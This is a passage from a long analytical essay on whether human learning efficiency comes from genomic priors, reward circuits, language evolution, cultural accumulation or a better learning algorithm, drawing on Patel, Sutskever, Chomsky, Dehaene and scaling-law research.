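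The genome network's links changed little from one module to the next, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. This resembles a cortex built from many slightly adjusted copies of one circuit. But the tasks suit such a design, because remembering 30 digits is much like remembering 29. Some genome networks also took a long time to start improving, depending on their random starting values. Training used gradient descent rather than anything like selection.

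### What evolution spent the bits on

If the genome can't list the brain's connections, it must contain something more compact. There are three main proposals for what that is.

Zador's answer is innate circuits and priors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, cites the failures of machines as evidence for built-in structure. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a simple network trained to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. Given 1111, it typically answers 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. People immediately see that the same rule applies to every digit. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit ways to represent abstract knowledge and reason with it.

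Some of his other evidence is out of date. The language model GPT-2 gave "at my mom's house" as the location of clothes left at the dry cleaner's, a mistake that today's models don't make. The copying example has held up better, but the missing prior, like the one for vision, can be stated in one sentence ("treat every digit the same way"), so the example isn't evidence that innate knowledge has to be extensive.

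Patel's June 2026 essay argues that the genome is far too small to hold the results of training like a language model's, because the largest models take up terabytes. He is responding to a common excuse for how much data AI needs, which is that billions of years of evolution were the human equivalent of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model adjusts its parameters by predicting text. He suggests that evolution mainly found the right hyperparameters, which are choices such as how many layers a network has, and the right loss functions, which measure the error that learning tries to reduce. The brain's equivalent of parameters would then be set within each lifetime.

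Correcting the genome's size from 3 gigabytes to 775 megabytes makes the shortage of space four times worse, which strengthens Patel's argument. But the size comparison is less decisive than it seems, because some networks can be compressed heavily. Patel estimates that leading models have about five trillion parameters. At one byte each, these would take up 5 terabytes, or about 6,500 times the genome's capacity. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a game-playing network about 3,500-fold with little loss, but nobody has done anything similar with a language model, which stores many unrelated facts that no short rule could generate. So Patel is right that the genome cannot contain the equivalent of a trained model's parameters. It could still contain a good deal of compressed knowledge, and in that looser sense evolution may have done some of the pretraining.

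Patel's second argument, which doesn't depend on the genome's storage capacity, is that pretrained AI models still need far more examples than people do to learn new skills. If evolution's head start fully explained people's efficiency, the models should match it after pretraining.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscientist who runs Convergent Research, thinks the most important things the genome encodes are reward functions, which determine what counts as success for the learner. He builds on Byrnes's distinction between the learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

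Byrnes's theory has to explain how genes can make a person fear something the brain has yet to learn about. The genome cannot wire the cortex's "spider" neurons to a fear response, because learning determines which neurons those will be. But the steering subsystem has its own crude senses. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, could detect a small dark thing moving quickly towards the body and trigger a flinch. Other circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the flinch from the cortex's activity at the time. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to trigger the flinch. The genome therefore has to specify only the detector, the flinch and a way of learning to predict it.

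This would take little space. Patel remarked in the interview that a reward function can be one line of computer code, and that a thousand such lines would still be short. At 50 characters a line, they would take up 50 kilobytes, less than 0.01% of the genome's capacity. But that figure leaves out the detectors. Patel went on to object that the spider reflex and everything like it must connect to a working visual system, and Marblestone agreed that wiring up the steering subsystem probably uses a lot of the genome.

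### Evidence that could separate the proposals

One test is to see which part of the brain is responsible for newborns' skills. In 1982, researchers removed the cortex from infant rats and found that the rats still seemed to suckle normally. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the human cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. This is evidence against finished circuits for these skills in the cortex, but not against innate circuits elsewhere, such as the brainstem, where Byrnes places them. Zador and Byrnes may disagree more about where the innate circuits are than about how much is innate.

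Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is a 2023 mouse brain atlas by Fei Chen and colleagues. Asterisk reports that it found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone told Patel that innate wiring needs distinct cell types because cells must carry different surface molecules to recognise the right partners. The cortex needs fewer types if it mostly repeats one design and learns the rest. This pattern fits Marblestone's view well, but also Zador's, because fixed reflexes need special cell types whether or not they also help train the cortex.

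Studies of teaching signals in songbirds and fruit flies bear more directly on Marblestone's proposal. Young songbirds copy the song of an older tutor, and some of their dopamine neurons respond to whether a note was closer to or further from the tutor's version. These error signals fade when the bird sings to a potential mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre called the mushroom body. A brain with a single all-purpose reward would not need this variety. Marblestone concedes that Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details", and neither example shows that the signals go to a general-purpose learner.

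Patel's hyperparameters are the hardest of the three to test separately, because every brain that learns must have some. Experimenters would have to change an animal's hyperparameters without changing its reflexes or rewards, and see whether it needed more or less experience to learn the same thing.

The most direct approach would be to measure how much of the genome each part of the brain uses. When Patel asked Marblestone for an estimate, Marblestone did not have one, but he suggested counting the genes that distinguish the steering subsystem's cell types and comparing that count with the number that distinguish, for example, visual cortex from auditory cortex. If the steering subsystem used most of the brain's share, there would be much better reason to think that the cortex learns by a rule with a short description. The storage limit does not show this, because even Baum's 10 megabytes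 would hold about 200,000 lines of code.

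## The recent appearance of language and cumulative culture

Much of what an adult human mind contains comes from other people, through language and culture, rather than from the genome or the person's own discoveries. No other living species has anything close to human grammar or keeps adding to its tools and knowledge to the same extent, and both abilities seem to have appeared recently. Two well-known arguments conclude from this that there was time for only one important biological change, but they differ on what it was. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick think it gave humans grammar, while the psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks it gave them a new way to learn from one another.

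### A single operation for grammar

Words in a sentence form nested groups. In "bought the book", "the" belongs with "book", and "bought" applies to the two together. Berwick and Chomsky's *Why Only Us* (2016) traces this structure to one operation, called Merge, which takes two items and forms a set from them. Martins and Boeckx use this phrase as an example in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019). Merging "the" and "book" gives {the, book}, and merging that set with "bought" gives {bought, {the, book}}. Because Merge can apply to the sets it forms, a finite vocabulary can produce an unlimited number of sentences.

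Merge can also take one of its two items from inside a set it has already built. Merging {bought, what} with its own member "what" gives {what, {bought, what}}. Chomsky's theory uses this operation to explain questions such as "What did she buy?", where "what" comes first although it refers to the thing bought. Linguists call this operation internal Merge and the joining of two separate items external Merge.

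Merge is a simple algorithm for building phrases, not a learning rule. A child still has to learn the words and conventions of the local language.

The argument for a single change depends on when language appeared. Berwick and Chomsky (2010) wrote that there were no languages roughly 100,000 years ago, and that the capacity for them was complete by about 50,000 years ago. They added that this capacity has hardly changed since, noting that a baby from an Amazonian tribe who grows up in Boston develops like any other child there. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), which Berwick and Chomsky co-wrote, puts the origin at 70,000 to 100,000 years ago. According to a review in *Inference* (2017), Berwick and Chomsky's 2016 book allows a wider window, from the first anatomically modern humans, some 200,000 years ago, to the last migration out of Africa.

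Berwick and Chomsky think this period was too short for a long series of changes, so they attribute Merge to a "minor mutation". The New York Review of Books reports that they place it in East Africa some 80,000 years ago. Chomsky told MIT News that it was probably "a very small change which had large effects".

They also argue, independently of the dates, that Merge could not have evolved gradually, because an operation either applies to its own output or it doesn't. In their words, "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield."

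### A single adaptation for culture

Tomasello's *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999) starts from the much longer period since humans and chimpanzees separated. According to Prosser (2001), in a review of the same title, Tomasello thinks even this period was too short for ordinary biological evolution to have produced so many new mental skills.

Tomasello's solution is that human ancestors came to understand other people as having intentions like their own. A child who sees what an adult is trying to do with a tool can learn what the tool is for as well as how it moves. Each generation can then start from the best version of an invention so far, an effect that researchers compare to a ratchet. On this view, culture made new skills over historical time out of abilities that people already had. Coturnix's *Books* (2006) quotes Tomasello's claim that this solves the time problem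 because it needs "one and only one biological adaptation", which could have happened at any point in human evolution.

The two arguments undermine each other. If there was time for both Merge and a new understanding of other people to evolve, neither argument gives a reason to rule out more changes. A shortage of time can limit how many changes took place, but we can't infer from it which ones they were.

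Tomasello's adaptation may also be less novel than he supposed. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, cites recent evidence that researchers have underestimated how well other apes reason about minds. Smith also finds that other animals have rudiments of several other abilities that language needs. Trained dogs, for example, can tell "take the bone to the ball" from "take the ball to the bone". Evolution may therefore have improved several existing abilities without producing any new ones.

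### How old language is

Speech leaves no fossils, so all dates for the origin of language are indirect. The newest evidence is genetic. In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) argue that the capacity for language must be older than the first lasting split between human populations, because every population today has full language. If the capacity had come later, some people should now lack language or have something very different in its place.

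The earliest split that geneticists can detect separated the ancestors of southern Africa's Khoisan peoples from everyone else. Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 estimates of its date, published between 2007 and 2023, and concluded that it happened about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The individual studies are much less precise, with error ranges that extend from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. The median estimate from studies of mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, is 110,000 years ago.

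This is a minimum age, so the capacity could be far older. It could also be somewhat younger if the two populations kept interbreeding after they separated, because a very useful gene could have spread from one to the other. But if the estimate is right, the dates of 70,000 to 100,000 years ago are too late, and so is a mutation 80,000 years ago.

Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, date language much earlier. They argue from fossils, genes, archaeology and linguistics that Neanderthals had something like modern speech. If so, language is at least as old as the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, which lived about half a million years ago.

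Archaeologists disagree about how to interpret the objects that people left behind. *The mystery of language evolution* (2014) argues that the steady innovation typical of modern people began very recently. Stone tools appear about 2.5 million years ago, but they improved only occasionally for most of the time since, and the paper holds that controlled fire, tools made of several parts and simple burials don't require a modern mind. Miyagawa and colleagues likewise note that symbolic objects such as engraved ochre and shell ornaments became routine only after about 100,000 years ago, and they suggest that language triggered the change.

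The essayist Sarah Constantin cites the gradual accumulation of skills in the same record as evidence against a single origin. Martins and Boeckx add that the signs of modern behaviour are scattered across times and places, and that archaeologists now attribute some of them to other human species. Gradual accumulation is the better reading of the early record, since one mutation could hardly explain skills that appeared hundreds of thousands of years apart. Something may still have sped up the process near the end.

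Even if language was completed only 80,000 years ago, that would not mean it evolved quickly, because it could have been developing for six million years. Its evolution should be timed from the first useful precursor, and *Evolution of speech-specific cognitive adaptations* reports that the last common ancestor of humans and other apes probably had many precursors. Some that it lacked, such as vocal mimicry, have evolved fairly quickly in other groups of animals.

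### One large mutation or several small ones

Even if everything had to happen within 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations, there would be enough time for several genetic changes. By the formula used earlier, a mutation that gives its bearers 1 per cent more offspring takes about 1,840 generations to spread through 10,000 people, and many such mutations can spread at once. Even Worden's strict rate for the nervous system would allow 400 bits in that time, far more than the 24 he supposed the key to grammar needed.

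de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the single mutation more directly. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's other assumptions and asked two questions about any helpful mutation: how likely is it to arise, and how likely is it to spread once it has?

A mutation that starts in one person often disappears by bad luck, however useful it is. In their model, its chance of taking over a reasonably large population is about

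1 − e^(−2s/(2+s))

where s is the advantage it gives. An s of 1 means twice as many offspring as other people have, and an s of 0.01 means 1 per cent more. The chance of taking over is 49 per cent in the first case and only 1 per cent in the second, which favours the large mutation.

But large mutations are extremely rare. If a species is already well adapted, theory predicts that the advantages of new helpful mutations follow an exponential distribution, with many small ones and very few large ones. The best available data, from viruses, gave an average advantage between 1/53 and 1/37. De Boer and colleagues used 1/30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. With that average, the share of helpful mutations with an s of at least 1 is e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

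At the copying error rate given earlier, each person had about 60 new mutations, so the 40 million people born in those 100,000 years would have had roughly 2.5 billion. Even if every mutation had been helpful, the chance that at least one gave such a large advantage would be about 1 in 4,000.

De Boer and colleagues then simulated a series of mutations arising and spreading until their advantages added up to 1. Their settings imply that each mutation that spread added about 0.065 on average, so a typical run needs around 16 of them. Nearly every run included at least one that added between 0.1 and 0.4. They conclude that language probably evolved through a moderate number of fairly important mutations.

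Data from viruses are a weak basis for a claim about people, but the result would hold even if the estimate were considerably wrong. If the average advantage were 1/10, only one in 22,000 helpful mutations would have an s of at least 1. The more serious limitation is that the model considers only the size of a mutation's advantage, not what the mutation does. If Merge at first gave people only 10 per cent more offspring, about one in 20 helpful mutations would be at least as good, and a mutation with that advantage would have a 9 per cent chance of spreading. Under the model, it is therefore very unlikely that one mutation produced the whole benefit of language, but Merge could still have begun with one mutation and become more valuable as others followed.

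That first mutation would have needed some use besides conversation, because the person who had it had nobody to talk to. De Boer and colleagues found that mutations are much less likely to spread if they help only when other people also have them. Berwick and Chomsky avoid this problem by treating language as a tool for thought that people only later used to communicate.

### Whether half of Merge is possible

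Martins and Boeckx dispute the claim that Merge must have come from one mutation because it can't be divided. They point out that a single step in a description of what a system does may depend on many brain circuits and many genes. Few people would conclude that counting or walking on two legs came from a single mutation, even though it is hard to imagine half of either. They know of no case in which a single mutation produced a new behaviour.

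They also suggest that Merge may have evolved in two steps. External Merge might have come first and allowed sentences with one clause inside another, such as "the cat the dog chased escaped". Internal Merge might have come later and allowed the crossed links between words in some Swiss German sentences, which take more memory to follow.

Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, reply that dividing Merge into external and internal versions adds complexity. Plain Merge forms a set from any two items. External Merge also requires the items to be separate, while internal Merge requires one to be inside the other. An ancestor with plain Merge would have had both at once. They also argue that the distinction between nested and crossed links comes from theories about strings of words, whereas Merge builds sets that have no word order. Internal Merge produces nested links even in a simple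 question like "where are you going".

Berwick and Chomsky have the stronger argument in this exchange about the two kinds of Merge. But they concede the general point that a simple operation need not have evolved in few steps, and they agree that the evolution of language involved many steps before Merge. Their remaining argument is a preference for the simplest account of one last step, which is a reasonable starting assumption but little evidence of how many genes that step involved. Merge may also be simple to describe but hard to evolve, since a brain might need much other machinery before a small change could give it Merge.

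### Languages that change faster than genes

Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom had defended the opposite view in a 1990 paper, "Natural Language and Natural Selection". They argued that grammar evolved gradually, as eyes did, because each improvement helped people communicate and so helped them survive and have children. This could explain even rules that serve no obvious purpose. People who talk to each other need the same rules, just as railways need the same width of track. Children who already lean towards the shared rules should learn them faster, so over time many of those rules would become innate.

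Nick Chater, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen challenged this in 2009 with simulations. They argued that languages change much faster than genes, so a linguistic rule would usually disappear before evolution could make it innate. The Indo-European family, which includes English, Russian and Hindi, spread from one source in less than 10,000 years.

In the simulations Smith describes, a feature of a language has two possible forms, and a learner guesses until the guess is right. A learner with a neutral gene guesses each form equally often and needs two tries on average. Other genes favour one form, which saves time if the language has that form and wastes time if it has the other.

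| Chance of guessing the favoured form | Average tries if the language has it | Average tries if it has the other form |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (neutral gene) | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 20 |
| 100% | 1 | never succeeds |

A biased learner gains a little speed when the language has the form it favours and loses much more when it doesn't. A learner with an 80 per cent bias is faster on average than a neutral learner only if the language has the favoured form more than 80 per cent of the time, and with a 95 per cent bias the threshold rises to 95 per cent. In the simulations, where faster learners had more children, genes for bias spread when the language was stable, but neutral genes outcompeted them when it changed quickly.

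*The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2012) added migration to simulations of genes adapting to language. When languages changed slowly, populations that separated ended up with different genes, each fitted to the local language. But Aboriginal Australians learn English readily, even though their ancestors separated from those of Europeans at least 40,000 years ago. In the simulations, only fast language change produced the pattern that exists today, many different languages and one shared ability to learn them. Even when the simulated language started out fixed and then changed increasingly fast over 2,000 generations, the early genetic adaptations to it disappeared.

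These results largely don't apply to Merge. If every language uses Merge, as Berwick and Chomsky hold, it is a fixed target, and genes have time to adapt to it. Baronchelli and colleagues modelled only features that vary between languages, though they think their results also count against a single mutation. Chater and Christiansen themselves allow for adaptations to stable features of language, such as the need to learn tens of thousands of words.

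Later models also weaken the objection to innate rules. In *Biology-Culture Co-evolution in Finite Populations*, de Boer and Thompson (2018) replaced the lopsided penalty on biased learners with equal gains and losses. In a population of 500 whose language changed about once every ten generations, a biased gene was about a third as likely to take over as it would have been if the language had stayed the same. With 15,000 people and a change every two generations, it was about a tenth as likely. Biased genes could still take over because a few biased speakers tend to shift the language towards the form they find easy.

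Cultural transmission may also keep innate biases weak. Smith describes a model in which a slight preference for one form, shared by many learners, is enough to make the whole population adopt it. Every child then hears that form constantly, so a strong bias has no advantage over a weak one. In the model, evolution therefore produces weak preferences quickly but never turns them into fixed rules. If so, the genome would have to encode very little about any particular grammar, and a learning mechanism older than language could account for most of how children learn it.

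### Where grammar could come from

If most rules of grammar aren't innate, something else must explain why languages are orderly. Smith and others have tested whether passing a language from one learner to the next is enough to produce that order. People in their experiments learned made-up words for coloured shapes, and each person's answers became the lesson for the next. When memory was the only pressure, the vocabulary shrank until one word covered many shapes. When people also had to communicate with the words, parts of words came to stand for colour or shape, so a newcomer could work out the name of an unfamiliar combination. No such system appeared when the same two people kept communicating and nobody new had to learn the words.

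Those volunteers already spoke a language and may have reused its structure. But when Smith and colleagues had baboons pass visual patterns from one animal to the next, the patterns also became more systematic. This shows that repeated learning can create some order in learners that have no grammar, although the patterns were nothing like sentences.

Researchers use artificial neural networks to study a different question, how much grammar a general learner can pick up from existing language. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, limits language models to at most 100 million words of training text, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence. One of its tests uses pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, scored about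 86 per cent, and about 81 per cent when trained on only 10 million words. Individual people agree with the official answers about 89 per cent of the time.

Nobody gave this model Merge or any other rule of grammar, and engineers use the same kind of network for pictures and proteins. A general learning method can therefore acquire most of the grammar in this test from about as many words as a child hears. The model still has some advantages over a child, because it reads the same text many times and gets its words already separated. It learned from sentences that people had produced. If people use Merge to produce sentences, the model's success shows that a learner can learn the resulting patterns without Merge, but not that such a learner could have created a language.

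### Culture as a faster way to accumulate knowledge

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that explaining the rapid growth of human abilities doesn't require a new learning algorithm. The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in ability that some researchers expect from AI, partly because human abilities grew so suddenly by evolutionary standards. Pope thinks the human case has a special explanation. Most animals lose nearly everything they learned when they die, so little besides genes passes from one generation to the next. Once humans could pass on even a small part of what they knew, knowledge began to accumulate.

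To estimate how much faster culture advances than genes, Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. That makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genome once. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster. Pope therefore expects that brains improved smoothly, and that the improvements made little visible difference until culture could build on them.

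The figure of 100,000 assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which nobody has measured. But even if each adjustment were worth a thousandth as much, culture would still be about 100 times faster, which is enough for the argument. Cultural accumulation also fits the archaeological record better than a late mutation does. It is slow while there is little to build on and speeds up later, so the same brains could produce a long period of sparse innovation followed by a rapid one.

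Pope's account still needs to explain why culture began to accumulate in humans and not in other apes. The way people learn to make stone tools suggests that no single ability was responsible. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, describe people who spent an average of 167 hours over 22 months learning to make them. Their understanding clearly improved, but their control of the hammer hardly did. Learners can't tell how hard or exactly where to strike just by watching an expert, so they have to rediscover this through long practice, with help along the way.

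This takes fine control of the hands, attention to how small actions serve a larger goal, and companions patient enough to teach. Stout and Hecht expect each of these to vary by degrees between species, and they think cumulative culture emerged piecemeal. Several small improvements, perhaps together with a larger brain, could have brought human ancestors to the point where more knowledge survived each generation than was lost. None of these changes had to alter the brain's learning rule, so culture would have started to accumulate whether that rule was simple or complicated.

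## Reading, mathematics and driving as skills too recent to have evolved

Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. By the formula used earlier, a new mutation that helped people read could have spread through even 10,000 people in that time only if it gave its carriers about 9 per cent more offspring from the start. That is very unlikely, because most people could not read until the last few hundred years. Cars and computer programs are much younger. If people learn to read, drive or program unusually well, it can't be because natural selection prepared them for those tasks in particular.

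### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later the company Safe Superintelligence, drew a larger conclusion from this in November 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. His argument has five steps:

1. People become reliably good at things with far less data than AI models need.
2. Where a skill was useful to our ancestors for many millions of years, an evolved prior may be the reason.
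3. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that explanation.
4. People learn them quickly and reliably all the same.
5. So people probably have "better machine learning, period".

Sutskever thinks evolution may well explain vision, hearing and movement. He believes that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. He uses mathematics and programming as his main evidence that people also have a more general ability to learn. When Patel pointed out that models already beat the average person at both, Sutskever replied that he was talking about how well people learn rather than how much they can do.

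The general mechanism in this conclusion need not be simple. Sutskever suspects that it relies on an undiscovered principle of learning, which he declined to describe. He also acknowledged that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case some of the human advantage would come from computing power.

### How much data people and models use

Patel quantified the first step in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words and word fragments), which is 50,000 to a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even counting the teenager's previous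 16 years of life.

The language figures compare learners with different levels of skill. A leading model ends up with a working knowledge of law, medicine, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no person has. Sutskever similarly says that a 15-year-old knows far less than a model but understands what they know more deeply. Some of the model's trillions of training tokens must therefore go toward breadth, though nobody has measured how many. For grammar alone, the gap in training data between models and children is much smaller, since GPT-BERT learned most of what its test covers from about as many words as a child hears.

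Larger models need less data to do equally well, so one might hope to close the gap by building a model as large as a brain. Patel's reply relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, named after a language model and published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) gives the formula as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. Researchers estimate A, B, α and β from the results of many training runs.

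Because the terms add up, an infinitely large model would remove the second term, the size error A/N^α, but not the third, the data error B/D^β. How much data that saves depends on how large the size error was. If developers divide a fixed amount of computing between size and data in the best way, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The original estimates were 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, so the size error is 0.82 times the data error. Removing the size error would let the data error grow to 1.82 times its old value without changing the loss, so the amount of data could shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5.

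This is Patel's "factor of ~10". A model that needed 10 trillion tokens would still need 1.2 trillion, about 6,000 times what a person hears and reads. The result hardly depends on the exact constants. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also discusses a later re-estimate, whose exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37 reduce the tokens needed by a factor of about seven. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that the two exponents are nearly equal in practice, which makes the two errors nearly equal too.

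Applying the formula to brains is much riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated to runs with more computing. The best balance for a language model is around 20 tokens per parameter. A brain with 100 trillion connections and 200 million words has half a million connections per word, which makes it about ten million times larger relative to its data than that balance. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) suggests that enormous networks, trained on little data with unusually large adjustments at each step, might generalise far better than today's. The essay rates its proposal as unlikely, but the Chinchilla experiments did not test anything like it.

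Patel concludes, probably correctly, that people are on a different scaling curve. But the Chinchilla constants describe networks that start from random values. A network that started with useful structure could follow a different curve with the same learning rule, so the formula gives no reason to prefer Sutskever's explanation to an evolved prior.

### Old circuits for new skills

Stanislas Dehaene, a cognitive neuroscientist, starts from the same fact as Sutskever but reaches a very different conclusion. In his lecture slides for the Collège de France, he calls it a paradox that reading and arithmetic each occupy similar, partly specialised regions in different people's brains, although evolution had no time to adapt the brain to either. Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen explain this by "neuronal recycling", in which a new cultural skill takes over circuits that evolved for another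 purpose but happen to suit it. *Dehaene's First Law*, published by Edge, adds that the further the new use is from the old one, the harder the skill is to learn.

Reading is the best-studied case. In all good readers, a small region on the underside of the left half of the brain, called the visual word form area, responds to written words. According to Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)*, a patient with epilepsy lost the ability to read normally after surgeons removed this region. *A universal reading network and its modulation by writing system* found the region equally active in French and Chinese children who read equally well, even though their scripts work very differently.

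Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults to separate the effects of reading from those of schooling. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults without going to school as children, and 31 had learned in childhood. The better people read, the more strongly this region responded to letters, even among those who had never been to school. In people who could not read, it responded to faces and objects. Its response to faces was somewhat weaker in readers, which suggested that the response to words had partly displaced it.

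Later studies of children suggest that reading displaces existing visual functions less than it first appeared to, and that it develops mostly in cortex that is not yet strongly specialized. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten French six-year-olds six or seven times each as they learned to read. Responses to words appeared in spots that had earlier responded weakly to tools, near the face region but separate from it. Those spots kept their preference for tools but developed a stronger one for words. Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024), in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, randomly assigned five-year-olds to 30 hours of lessons in either letters or spoken language. After two weeks, the two groups' visual responses had changed in different ways, but children whose response to words grew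 did not show a weaker response to faces or cars.

Reading still settles in nearly the same brain region in everyone. Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026), in *The reading brain*, attribute this to connections that are probably present at birth. The region receives detailed information from the centre of the visual field and has links to the language network, which people already use to name objects and to match lip movements with speech sounds. A child therefore has connections suited to reading, though no prior for reading itself.

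Sutskever's argument is weakest here. The recent origin of a skill rules out only a prior that evolved for that skill. A prior that evolved for something else can still help if it fits the skill's structure.

Reading is also a poor example of fast learning. The French children read about 33 words a minute after a year of school and about 59 after two years. Learning to drive takes 20 hours, perhaps because steering a car is closer to how animals have always moved. That fits Dehaene's rule, but the rule is hard to test because nobody has an independent way to measure the distance between an old use and a new one.

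### Number and code

Sutskever's own examples are mathematics and programming, for which the evidence for old circuits is more mixed. Many animals can tell which of two groups is larger without counting. *The Sense of Number in Fish* lists mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish among them, and reports that chicks can do it within hours of hatching. *The Enculturated Move From Proto-Arithmetic to Arithmetic* describes New Zealand robins that can distinguish one, two, three and four objects, but can distinguish larger groups only when one is at least twice the size of the other. Researchers don't know whether all these species inherited the ability from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that human newborns also have this ability and that it improves throughout childhood.

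Researchers dispute how much this helps with school arithmetic. The usual view is that children learn the meaning of "seven" by attaching the word to their rough sense of that quantity. *The Symbol Grounding Problem Revisited* challenges this and proposes that number symbols get much of their meaning from their relations to one another. Even on the usual view, a sense too rough to reliably distinguish 24 objects from 25 provides little of what algebra requires. Advanced mathematics is a better example for Sutskever's argument than reading, because the known priors cover so little of it.

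In *Learning to program 'recycles' preexisting frontoparietal population codes of logical algorithms* (2025), Yun-Fei Liu and Marina Bedny looked directly for the old circuit behind programming by scanning the brains of 22 students before and after their first Python course. Before the course, the students read plain-English descriptions of short programs that either repeated a step (a "for" loop) or made a choice (an "if" statement). Activity in a network that people use for logical reasoning already differed between the two kinds. After the course, activity in the same network also differed between them when the students read real code.

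Bedny told Rosen (2025), in *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program*, that people might even be born with this ability. The study cannot show that, because college students have already spent years following instructions and reasoning about conditions. The result is also less of a problem for Sutskever than the reading studies are. *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* found that programmers understand code mainly with regions that people use for many kinds of demanding task. A general reasoning system that can handle programming is close to what Sutskever has in mind, although brain scans only show which regions are active and can't identify the learning rule that produced the ability.

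### Skills that people made learnable

People also shaped these skills to suit themselves. Cognition and Culture reports Dehaene and Cohen's view that writing systems evolved culturally towards shapes that brains can learn. Similarly, made-up vocabularies in Smith's experiments became more orderly as they passed from one learner to the next. Programming languages use familiar words such as "if" and "while", and teachers arrange the exercises from easy to hard. Engineers gave cars a steering wheel and pedals that human limbs can manage, and would have designed cars very differently if most adults had needed 2,000 hours of practice to drive. Road builders added painted lines and signs.

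The recent skills that most people can learn are not a fair sample of possible new tasks, because they survived because people could learn them. This may make the human learning mechanism look more general than it is. A fairer test of its generality would use a new task that doesn't fit what people already know.

In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on prior knowledge when they learn a simple video game. Players climb ladders, avoid monsters and collect a key, and people normally finished in under two minutes. The researchers then redrew the game so that its objects no longer looked like what they were. When the main visual clues were all hidden at once, people took more than 20 minutes and explored almost at random. Most of these changes had little effect on a learning program tested on a smaller version, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects. Video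 games are a recent invention, but most of people's speed at this one came from what they already knew about older things such as ladders and keys.

### What a new driver already knows

A similar objection to the driving comparison, made in 2026, is that a teenager who learns to drive in 20 or 30 hours is adapting a mind that has already had nearly two decades of training in how objects move, what other people are likely to do and what happens in a collision. Its proponents add that a self-driving network has to fit on a computer inside the car, which makes it far smaller than a brain. The small size matters more than Patel's factor of ten suggests, because that figure assumes a well-balanced model. If driving followed a similar law and the error from small size were three times the error from limited data, unlimited size would save a factor of about 140 by the same formula.

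The amount of data in those two decades depends on what one counts. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea-pig eyes that a human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second. By age 16, that would come to some 3 × 10¹⁵ bits, about twice what it takes to store 100 trillion tokens at 16 bits each. Patel estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses together. The lower figure is more reasonable because, as *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out, most of what people see barely changes from one second to the next. Patel adds that people who are blind or deaf are just as intelligent in general, so human intelligence can't come from the volume of sights and sounds.

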